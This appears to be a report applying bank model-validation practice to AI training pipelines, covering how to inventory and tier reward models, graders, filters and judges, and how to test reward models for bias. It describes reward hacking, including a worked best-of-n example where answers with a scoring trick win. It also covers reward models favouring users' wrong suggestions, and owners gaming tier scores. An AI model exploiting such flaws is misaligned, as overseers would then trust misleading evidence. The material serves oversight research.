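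JPMorgan also left the office's limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million. Because the new model's risk estimates were about half the old model's, the same limit allowed roughly twice as much trading. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March, measured by the amounts the contracts covered. On April 6, the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank then restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

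### A correct warning that the traders rejected

A second model, the *comprehensive risk measure*, gave a much better picture. The bank's central analysts used it to estimate how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress. Their estimate rose from just under $2 billion on January 4 to $6.3 billion for February 22. A technical fault delayed the results until early March, still before the traders made some of their largest purchases.

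The office's staff had welcomed a model that halved their reported risk, but they disputed one that had tripled it. Their chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the figures looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's model group replied that $33 billion of extra positions entirely explained the latest rise. The subcommittee concluded that by the time he had persuaded the head of the office, it was too late. The model's $6.3 billion estimate matched the eventual loss partly by luck, because it was an estimate of a bad case, not a forecast. Even so, the model had correctly shown that the danger was growing.

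Hagan also looked for a way to lower the result without changing the model. The bank applied this measure to part of the portfolio and a different one to the rest, and he proposed dividing the positions between the two to minimize the total capital requirement. A colleague warned him not to put such things in email. The bank then let him choose the initial split, on condition that existing trades stayed where he had put them. Validators could have approved both models and still missed this, because the problem was which positions went into each.

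Outside oversight failed too. JPMorgan had sent the OCC internal emails about the new VaR model, and the OCC asked no questions at the time. In November 2012, the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "weak" and an unsafe and unsound practice. beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* records that the Federal Reserve's inspector general also examined the Fed's supervision of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and recommended improvements. Forensic Legibility puts the regulatory fines at more than $1 billion.

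Better validation might not have prevented the whole loss. The traders also hid losses and exceeded other risk limits, one by more than 1,000%, and managers let them continue. But an OCC model expert told the subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk instead of adding to it.

### What happens across many banks

Germany's 2007 reform of bank capital rules provides better evidence than any single case of how often bank models go wrong, and in which direction. The reform let banks choose between traditional capital charges and charges based on their own estimates of risk. Banks moved to the new approach in stages, so researchers could compare loans under both approaches in the same economy. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had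 more to gain.

In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. With an error of that size, a bank that expected 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers would actually see 150 to 200. In the 2014 version, they had also found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates, so the banks were making riskier loans in the part of their business where they reported too little risk.

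A recession can distort any comparison of predictions with defaults. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. If one bank puts the borrower's probability of default at 1% and another puts it at 2%, the difference cannot come from the borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic than others.

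The gap in estimated default probability across a whole portfolio could reach one percentage point. In their working paper, Plosser and Santos calculated that a gap of this size could increase a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 capital ratio, a standard measure of a bank's ability to absorb losses, by as much as 33%. A ratio of 9% would become about 12% without the bank raising any money.

They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan interest rates less well. Optimism alone would not cause this, because a bank that subtracted half a point from every estimate would still give riskier borrowers higher estimates, and those estimates would still be linked to interest rates. The low-capital banks seem to have put less information into their estimates as well.

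Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues measured how much estimates differed among American banks lending to the same company. The median gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate. Some disagreement is healthy, because one bank may know things about a borrower that another does not. But with gaps this large, the capital behind a loan can depend heavily on which bank holds it.

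These studies all concern estimates that banks report to regulators, and optimistic estimates can reduce the capital a bank must hold. Banks have no similar incentive to use a fraud model that misses fraud. The results therefore probably overstate the bias in bank models generally, but they are a fair guide to what happens when a model's owner benefits from a particular answer.

### The case for the regime

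No published study seems to have compared models before and after validation, or banks with strong validators and banks with weak ones. Defenders of the regime reasonably point out that when a validator stops a faulty model, the loss never happens and the bank has no reason to publish the story. Outsiders would therefore see mostly failures even if validation usually worked. This explains why the benefits are invisible, but not how large they are.

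*The Value of Diversity in Bank Credit Portfolios* (2018), a Banking Perspectives article from a credit data company, cites detailed analysis suggesting that large banks' models are conservative and not a source of undue risk. This is hard to reconcile with the German results, although both could be true of different banks or periods. The article also describes a dispute among regulators, some of whom would prefer every bank to use the same standard formula. A common formula would make banks easier to compare and make it harder for them to look safer than they are, but any mistake in it would affect all of them at once.

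Defenders can also argue that the procedure is well designed and that the failures came from a lack of independence. The JPMorgan case gives this some support, because the reviewers found the spreadsheet problem before launch, as validation is meant to do, but approved the model anyway. CFO's summary of the task force report notes that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

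However, anyone who makes this defence concedes a good deal, because independence is supposed to be part of the procedure, and JPMorgan had it on paper. German banks underreported risk even though they needed their supervisor's approval to use their own capital models.

There is some evidence that banks report more problems when their supervisor is stricter. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares federal and state supervision of the same American banks. Federal regulators downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did, and under federal supervision the banks reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks. The study covers supervision in general, not model validation specifically.

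### When it seems to work

The regime looks strongest where real outcomes arrive quickly and a bad result has automatic consequences. Banks test the VaR models they use for capital against their actual trading results every day. *Risk.net*'s *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that JPMorgan's losses exceeded its estimate on two days in a quarter, by as much as 50%, bringing the total to six such days in nine months. That automatically raised a multiplier in the bank's capital formula for the first time since 2022. Loan defaults take much longer to appear, so a biased estimate can do harm for years. Some of the systems used to train an AI model may never face a test as clear as daily trading results.

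Where outcomes take a long time to appear, more depends on the reviewers' power to stop a model. At JPMorgan, a rule that essential repairs must be finished before launch would have kept the old VaR model in use and the bank in breach of its limit. Reviewers also need to know when to be suspicious, and the subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower a bank's reported risk. This rule is crude, but people can apply it without understanding the mathematics, and it would have flagged the new VaR model on its first day. The bank would still have needed to reset the trading limit.

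Some errors are visible only to someone who can compare several companies. Plosser and Santos found the bias in the syndicated loans because regulators had collected estimates from several lenders to the same borrower. A validator inside one bank sees only that bank's estimate and may be unable to tell that it is the lowest.

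## Listing and ranking the systems in a training pipeline

A company can only check the systems it knows it has. JPMorgan had at least listed its risk models and sorted them into tiers when the London Whale losses began. An AI developer that wants to adopt the banks' practice may have to start from nothing. It needs to list every auxiliary system in the training pipeline and then rank them so that reviewers can decide where to spend their time.

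### Deciding what belongs on the list

Suppose the imagined chatbot company copies the definition of a model from SR 26-2, by the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators, which excludes fixed rules and generative AI. A keyword filter that drops any web page containing a listed word is a fixed rule, and so is a grader that runs a program against a set of software tests. A language-model judge is generative AI. The company's list would therefore omit all three, along with much of what determines how the chatbot turns out.

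The reward model would probably stay on the list, because it uses a statistical method to turn an answer into a number. But developers usually build reward models from language models, so someone who wanted to shorten the list could exclude the reward model by calling it generative AI.

The regulators wrote their definition for loans and trading, so it fits AI training badly. A better test for a pipeline is whether an error in a system could change the main model, the evidence about it, or its protection. Any system that could affect one of these goes on the list, regardless of how sophisticated it is. The keyword filter qualifies because a list of obscene words might include "breast" and remove thousands of pages about cancer, which would leave the chatbot worse at medical questions. The judge qualifies because managers who trust its marks might release a worse chatbot than they think they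 have.

Taken literally, this test would also cover the compiler, the graphics chips and the power supply. The company can reasonably limit the list to systems that select, write, score, screen or monitor content, and leave everything else to ordinary software and hardware testing. People who label data are not systems, so they get no entries, but the instructions they follow belong in the entry for any model trained on their labels. A tool that sorts customers' chats by topic for the marketing team stays off the list until someone uses its labels to choose training data.

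The effect test makes the list longer, but an entry might take an hour to write. Only listed systems can be ranked, and the ranking determines which ones someone spends weeks on.

### What an entry contains

The reward model's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores chat answers in training, for helpfulness and for refusing dangerous requests |
| Owner | A named engineer on the preference team |
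| Version | 4.2, with a hash of the model file |
| Base model | An open-weight language model, release 3.1 |
| Training data | 600,000 human choices, made under version 7 of the labelling instructions |
| What it feeds | The chatbot's reinforcement learning, and the selection of practice prompts |
| Known limits | Favours long answers; few choices came from speakers of Hindi |
| Last validation | May 14, on version 4.1; two findings still open |

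This entry shows a problem, because reviewers validated version 4.1 but the company is training with 4.2. The *hash* is a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so reviewers can confirm which version a training job loaded.

The choice of base model can affect what a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored the words in its vocabulary as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work that the paper cites, one developer had trained two reward models on the same human choices,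 and the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of data. The effect was medium-sized and they measured it mainly on single words, so it is hard to say how much it would change a chatbot's longer answers. The finding is still a good reason to record the base model, because nobody could discover the bias by reading the human choices.

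The "What it feeds" field is probably the most useful and the hardest to keep correct. This reward model has two uses, which the company should rank separately because a model that compares finished answers well may be poor at choosing prompts.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already produce a similar list, called a *software bill of materials*. It is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components and their dependencies on one another. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, security teams can use these inventories to find which products contain it.

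The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of an AI version in May. The elements are fields in seven groups, which cover the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several auxiliary systems fit into these groups. A dataset's entry can list the tools that filtered and labelled it, and the methods that produced any synthetic data. A model's entry includes its predecessors and training techniques, and the security fields include input and output filters.

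The list has no element for reward models or graders. A company could write "reinforcement learning from human feedback" under training techniques without listing the reward model. Part of the difficulty is that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines only two relationships between components: one includes another, or one largely derives from another. A chatbot doesn't include its reward model, which stays at the company, and doesn't derive from it the way a fine-tuned model derives from its predecessor. An inventory for auditors needs more relationships, such as "scored by" and "filtered by". The list is voluntary and open to expansion, so developers can add them.

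CycloneDX, a file format for bills of materials that the standards body Ecma International adopted in December 2025, can record more detail. Its "formulation" section can list the steps that produced a component, including how a model was trained, and it separates the steps a developer declares from those someone observed. A company can also put this section in a separate file with its own access rules, which would let customers see the list of components and auditors see how they were produced. The format also has a useful label for completeness, with options that include "incomplete" and "unknown".

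The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an imaginary text-to-speech model and lists its predecessor, training data, error rate and known weaknesses. This covers much of the table above but leaves out the date of last validation. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticises both CycloneDX and its main rival, SPDX, for handling datasets poorly, because neither format properly records whether a dataset was used for training or testing. A reviewer needs that information to check a filter that is supposed to keep test questions out of the training data.

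People forget to update records, whatever the format. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) therefore had the training platform write the record. An engineer submits the data, base model and settings, and the platform runs the job in a closed environment, hashes every input and output, and signs the result. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files, with a negligible effect on speed.

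The drawback is that engineers can't run their own code on the platform, only approved workflows for fairly simple models, whereas AI developers rewrite their training code all the time. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept. *AIGen* (2026) would be easier to fit into an existing company. It takes facts from MLflow, a tool in which engineers log training runs, and uses a language model to fill in the rest from scattered documents. By the effect test, that language model needs an entry too, since its mistakes could change the evidence about the main model.

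### Grouping thousands of graders

A developer may train on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader (even Avalon-M1 had 147 practice environments), and an inventory with a page for each would be too long to read. One entry can cover a family of graders that share code, a base model and a purpose and differ only in their tasks. For example, the graders for two thousand coding tasks are a family if they all use one program to run the software tests, and so are language-model graders that differ only in their marking guides. Any grader that alone produces more than 1% of the training scores, or that scores safety, should have its own entry.

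Reviewers can test a random sample of a family's members to check whether they are as alike as the entry implies. If 5% of the coding graders were broken, a random sample of 59 would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of including none of them. Finding no broken graders in the sample is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 5% are broken. But 5% of 2,000 is still 100 graders, so sampling only suits families in which a single broken member does little harm.

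### Finding the systems nobody listed

An engineer who adds a filter may not know about the inventory and so leave it unlisted. The training code is the best place to look for such additions. Every grader has to pass a score to the training algorithm, so a reviewer can find each place where the code receives a score and trace it back to its source. The reviewer can also trace every line that loads a model file or calls another company's model. This search misses anything that engineers ran by hand or deleted afterwards.

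Reviewers can use logs to fill some of the gaps in the list. Compute logs show which jobs ran on the company's chips, for how long, and who started them. A reviewer can match each job to an entry on the list and ask about any that don't match. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors access to information on how a company allocates its computing power. Bills from other AI companies help reviewers find judges that run elsewhere. A keyword filter uses almost no computing power, but reviewers can look for one by checking whether fewer documents come out of a step than went in, for example nine billion pages out of ten billion.

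Comparing two separate searches also gives an estimate of how many systems both missed. Suppose the code search finds 180 systems and the log search finds 150, with 120 found by both, so 210 are known. The code search found 120 of the 150 systems in the logs, or 80%. If it found 80% of all systems, there are about 225, and both searches missed about 15. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low here, because systems that are hard to find in the code are often hard to find in the logs too.

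### A simple score

Banks judge materiality by exposure and purpose, and the company can score each from 1 to 3. For a training pipeline, it makes sense to also score whether a later check would catch an error and whether the company could undo it, each from 0 to 2.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: share of the documents, scores, marks or messages at its stage | | Under 1% | 1% to 20% | Over 20% |
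| Purpose | | Convenience or appearance | General ability | Safety, or evidence for a release decision |
| Later check | A named check would almost certainly catch the error | A check might catch it | No check would catch it | |
| Undoing the error | Within days, with no lasting effect | After weeks of work, or with some lasting effect | Only by repeating the main training run, or not at all | |

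The total ranges from 2 to 10. Systems with a total of 8 or more are in tier 1, those with 5 to 7 are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3.

The score leaves out how likely the system is to be wrong, because when a system is first listed, often only its owner has an opinion about that. The weights are arbitrary, and a company could defend different ones. It matters more that two people scoring the same system reach nearly the same total, so the table uses percentages and named checks wherever possible.

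### How aviation ranks its tools

Aircraft makers have long ranked software that never leaves the ground. Their engineers use some tools to write the code that flies the aircraft and others to check it, and a faulty tool of either kind could end in a crash. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the standard for approving these tools. Engineers give each tool a level from 1, the strictest, to 5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the aircraft software is, from A for the most critical to D. Combining Pothon's account with a table from Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, gives these levels:

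| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fail to detect an error, where engineers use its result to justify skipping some other check | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fail to detect an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A program that writes code automatically belongs in the top row, and one that checks whether code follows the house style belongs in the bottom row. The middle row exists because aviation relies on several overlapping checks. Pothon explains that engineers who drop another check because of one tool's result are assuming that the tool finds errors thoroughly enough without it. Rapita Systems adds that a tool needs approval when nobody verifies its output. The score includes a question about later checks for the same reason.

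In the chatbot's pipeline, filters, generators, reward models and graders can introduce errors, while the evaluation judge and the safety classifier can only miss them. A judge belongs in the middle row if its scores were a reason the company stopped having people read answers.

However, the gap between the top row and the others is too wide for AI. Engineers can read and test automatically written code, so they have several chances to find an error, whether a tool inserted it or one checking tool missed it. Nobody can read a chatbot's billions of internal numbers that way, so most of the evidence comes from tests. A missed error should therefore rank nearly as high as an inserted one. Some AI systems also move between rows. For example, a monitor changes rows when developers start to use it in training.

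Aviation has a useful rule for systems that feed other systems. FAS, a forum that answers industry questions about the standard, explains that engineers must also assess the tools they use to build a tool. If one of these tools could introduce an error that nobody would check for, it takes the same level as the tool being built. By this rule, a model that labels data for the reward model would take the reward model's tier, even if its owner sees it only as a way to save labour.

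According to Pothon, the standard's writers meant it for other industries too and let each set its own criteria. Approval covers a tool only for a particular use, which supports ranking the reward model's two uses separately.

### Ten systems, scored

Here is how ten systems in the imagined company's pipeline might score:

| System | A model under SR 26-2? | Exposure | Purpose | Later check | Undoing | Total | Tier |
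|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter for web pages | No | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Quality classifier for web pages | Yes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Filter that removes test questions | No | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Question writer (synthetic data) | No | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Reward model | Probably | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Code graders (2,000 sets of software tests) | No | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
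| Essay grader (a language model) | No | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Formatting grader (a fixed rule) | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation judge | No | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Safety classifier | Probably | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The keyword filter, the crudest system on the list, is tied for the highest score. It processes every web page, nobody checks what it removes, and the final tests contain few questions on the topics it might remove entirely. Correcting a mistake would mean repeating the main training run. The quality classifier processes the same pages and its mistakes are just as hard to undo, but the company first trains small trial models on the filtered text, and a bad classifier would almost certainly make those models worse.

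If the company hired people to read enough of the dropped pages to catch such mistakes, the keyword filter would also fall to 7 and leave tier 1. Teams can therefore reduce the scrutiny of their systems by adding effective checks.

The safety classifier gets a 2 for undoing because the company can replace it in an afternoon but cannot recall a dangerous answer. The bank definition would exclude seven of the ten systems, including two of the four in tier 1.

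Four in ten is a lot for a top tier, but this list contains mostly important systems. If a company with a full inventory of several hundred systems finds much more than a tenth of them in tier 1, it should raise the threshold, or its reviewers will skim.

### What each tier triggers, and what reopens a review

In tier 1, people outside the team that built the system validate it before anyone uses it in the pipeline. They examine the design and data, run their own tests, try to fool the system, and can stop the launch until the owner finishes essential repairs. In tier 2, an outside reviewer reads the owner's test results and repeats some of the tests. In tier 3, the owner's tests and automatic monitoring are enough, and reviewers pick a few systems at random each quarter to check that they belong in that tier.

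A validation applies to the system as it was when it was tested. The company should reopen it after a change of base model, new training data, a rewritten marking guide, a different threshold or a new use. It should also reopen the validation when a later check is lost, for instance because the company stops training trial models to save money, or when the system's share of the work grows, as when a grader goes from producing 1% of the training scores to 30%. These last two changes are easier to miss because the system itself stays the same.

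Reviewing every small update would halt training, so the company needs a threshold for how large a change must be to reopen a review, as EU regulators had for changes to banks' capital models. For a reward model, the company could keep 10,000 pairs of answers, score them with the old and new versions, and reopen the review if the preferred answer changes in more than 2% of pairs. Pairs that concern safety need a separate, stricter limit, because the 200 reversals allowed overall could include every question about explosives.

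Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. The company could apply the same rule to validations inside the pipeline. The software that starts training jobs would compare each tier 1 system's hash with the hash that the reviewers approved, and block the job if the two hashes differed.

### Shared ancestors

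The essay grader scored 1 for later checks because the evaluation judge might catch wrong answers that the grader had rewarded. That check is less useful the more the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of answers with a particular flaw, such as an invented quotation, both could miss between 1% and 10% of those answers, as with the bank's income and fraud models. A shared base model brings the figure closer to 10%.

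The cases in between follow a simple formula. If *p* is the rate at which each system misses the flaw and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the joint miss rate is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations by having AI judges choose the better of two answers. Putting their average figures into the formula, with *p* at 10%, gives the following:

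| The two systems | Correlation of errors | Joint miss rate | Flawed answers that pass both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| A frontier model and a smaller open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% | 163 |
| Two of Google's Gemini models | 0.40 | 4.6% | 460 |
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% | 478 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% | 1,000 |

By these figures, a company would do almost nothing to solve the problem by buying its judge and grader from different suppliers. The average correlation for one group, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, was even higher, at 0.56. The correlations cover all the errors these judges made on a standard test, so the figure for one specific flaw could be quite different.

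Other measurements suggest that ancestry does matter but is only part of the explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had no obvious connection.

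A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of system that marks against a guide. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human markers.

The smaller open-weight model's greater independence does little more than make up for its lower accuracy. The open-weight judges in the comparison by Hossain and colleagues chose the wrong answer about 34% of the time. If a grader misses 10% of flaws and such a judge misses 34%, a correlation of 0.07 between their misses gives a joint miss rate of about 4.4%, which is hardly better than the rate for two strong models from different companies.

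Adding correlated judges provides less evidence than adding independent ones. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

The imagined company can measure the overlap by giving the essay grader and the evaluation judge 1,000 answers that people have confirmed to be flawed. If each misses 100, and 50 of those are the same answers, the joint miss rate is 5% and the correlation is 0.44. The judge is then a much weaker check than the company assumed. If reviewers decide it no longer counts as a check, the essay grader's score for later checks rises from 1 to 2, which raises its total to 8 and moves it to tier 1.

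A shared ancestor model can also link a judge to the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on text from a related generator. Its measure of favouritism averaged 23.6% when the judge and the generator were the same model, 19.3% when one was descended from the other, and 2.8% when they came from the same family but different series. If the question writer and the evaluation judge share a base model, the chatbot may score well partly because it learned to write like the judge.

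Sorting the inventory by base model would make such links visible. If the question writer, the reward model, the essay grader and the evaluation judge all descend from one open-weight model, the same flaw could enter the training data, receive high scores in training and go undetected in the final test, while each system's own validation report looked acceptable. The base model should have its own entry, in the same tier as its highest-ranked descendant.

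### How the list and the ranking go wrong

Outdated entries are the most common failure. For example, an entry may describe version 4.1 when the engineers have moved on to 4.3, so the validation covers neither the new training data nor the new threshold. Comparing the hashes in the inventory with those in the training logs will reveal this within minutes. It can also turn up dead entries for systems that no job has used for months.

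A harder problem is that owners have a reason to score their own systems low, since a lower tier means less delay. One sign of this is many systems scoring 7, just below the threshold, and very few scoring 8. A reviewer can test for it by re-scoring thirty random entries without seeing the owners' scores. Honest disagreements should go in both directions, so if the owners' totals average a point lower than the reviewer's, that gap is a rough estimate of the owners' bias.

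Owners can also lower a system's exposure rating by splitting it up. A grader that produces 10% of the training scores is rated 2 for exposure, but if it is split into twelve graders, each is rated 1. The inventory would then contain a suspicious number of entries with the same code and exposures just under 1%. Adding up exposure by family removes the advantage of splitting.

Later checks are the easiest part of the score to exaggerate, because almost any test might catch an error. Reviewers should ask for an example of something the check has caught, or plant a few known errors and see whether it finds them. They should also read the entries together to see whether owners are relying on each other's systems, since each entry can look reasonable alone. For example, the essay grader's owner may rely on the evaluation judge to catch mistakes, while the judge's owner assumes that the grader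 has already removed the worst answers.

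## Testing reward models and graders

The imagined company's reward model is in tier 1, so people outside the preference team have to validate version 4.2 before it scores answers in training. These reviewers get results sooner than a bank's validators, who may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. A reward model scores an answer almost at once, and reviewers can give it as many test answers as they like. But they can't look up the true quality of a piece of advice the way a bank can eventually see whether a borrower repaid. They therefore need several kinds of test, since the ones that are easiest to run miss a lot.

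### Accuracy on held-out choices

Developers usually begin by measuring how often the reward model agrees with human choices that were not used to train it. Suppose it agrees with 720 out of 1,000. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 69% and 75%.

Whether 72% is good depends on how often people agree. If two labellers who judge the same pair agree 75% of the time, each sides with the majority view about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority view would then match only about 85% of the recorded choices.

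A bigger problem is that the held-out choices come from the same people as the training choices and reflect the same habits. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from public preference datasets in which people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content, would therefore score up to 63%. Learning this rule can raise a reward model's score on the held-out test.

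Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark built to expose this kind of shortcut. RM-Bench presents each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. The right answer has the richer style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in hard pairs. The reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of easy pairs, 70.6% of pairs with matching styles and 42.4% of hard pairs. Its overall accuracy was a respectable 66.9%, even though its accuracy on hard pairs was below the 50% expected by chance.

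Wang and colleagues then changed the weight of each training pair to reduce the reliance on style. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell to 73.6% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy only went from 66.9% to 66.4%, so anyone who tracked that number alone would have missed both changes. They would also have missed that the new version did far worse on sensitive-sounding questions that deserved an answer, a problem the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs.

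### Pairs that differ in one trait

Reviewers can look for a bias directly by writing two versions of an answer that differ in one trait and checking which gets the higher score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on five public reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Trait | What the researchers varied | What they found | Did a simple correction help? |
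|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Right answers to school maths problems, at about 170 or 480 words, each against a wrong answer of about 180 | Length affected all five models, in different directions | Yes |
| Expressed doubt | An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer included doubt | Yes |
| Position | Where the right option stood in a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions | For three models |
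| Agreement with the user | A wrong answer suggested in the user's question | Models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases | No |
| Style of a particular AI model | How typical each answer was of ten language models | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | No simple fix found |

The length results partly reflect earlier fixes. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance on ordinary pairs, but often picked the right answer when it was padded. Developers trained the newer models on data curated to remove this preference for length, and several now penalise length so heavily that they can score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

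Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models side with the user, using only questions that the model got right when the user suggested nothing, so its errors came from the suggestion rather than a lack of knowledge. One of the newer models sided with a mistaken user 58% of the time. It also sided with a correct user 99.6% of the time, so a test with only correct suggestions would have rated it excellent.

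Their correction changes the long list of numbers, *h*, that the reward model produces for each answer and uses to compute its score. The researchers averaged *h* over the long answers and over the short ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction, *p*. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p* removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. This greatly reduced the length bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

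The same method failed for agreement with the user, because users are often right. Removing the direction for agreement also removed useful information, so the models sided less with correct users too. The right correction strength also differed between models. In a related test of whether high stated confidence went with correct answers, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a fix that worked on one reward model will work on the next.

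Paired tests find only the biases that someone thought to test for. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tried to address this by training a language model to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and suggest which trait explains the gap. They then added the trait to the low-scoring answer and removed it from the high-scoring one. A suggestion passed only if the low score rose and the high score fell. For one public reward model, 48% of suggestions passed, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o without special training. More than half still failed, so reviewers should treat such suggestions as ideas for tests. Because rewriting an answer tends to change more than one thing, checking in both directions is a sensible precaution for any paired test.

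### Letting something optimise against the score

Training is a harder test of a reward model than a held-out set of answers that people happened to collect, because the training algorithm keeps making high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score highly only because of an error in the reward model. Reviewers can imitate this with little compute through *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

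The usual measure of how hard this pushes is the *KL divergence* between the selected answers and the chatbot's ordinary ones. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the selection has made the answers that it picks. Suppose *u* is an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of *n* has a probability density of *n*·*u*^(*n*−1), because the other *n* − 1 answers must all rank below it. The average of log *u* under that density is −1/*n*, so the average of log(*n*·*u*^(*n*−1)) is

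KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. The formula is exact when no two answers tie.

An invented example shows what can go wrong as *n* grows. Suppose the quality of the chatbot's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except that one answer in 200 contains a worthless trick that gets it a higher score than every answer without the trick.

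| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL in nats | Chance of selecting the trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2% | 78 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 8% | 87 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 27% | 71 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 72% | 28 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then falls sharply. This reward model would correctly rank about 99% of random pairs of answers.

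Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model to represent true quality. Developers had already run into the problem, and by then it was standard to penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, which helps to limit the problem.

The company could take 500 prompts, have the chatbot write 64 answers to each, and ask people to rate the answer the reward model scores highest among the first *n*, for *n* = 1, 4, 16 and 64, without seeing the scores. If the ratings peak at 16, the reward model needs repair or training must stop early. A good result at 64 is only mildly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can move the chatbot much further from its starting point. Reaching a distance of 10 nats by best-of-*n* would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. The two methods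 also change the chatbot in different ways, so they may do different amounts of harm at the same distance.

### Repairs that move the bias elsewhere

If the reviewers find a length bias and the preference team corrects it, the new version will pass a repeat of the length test. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why passing that test is not enough.

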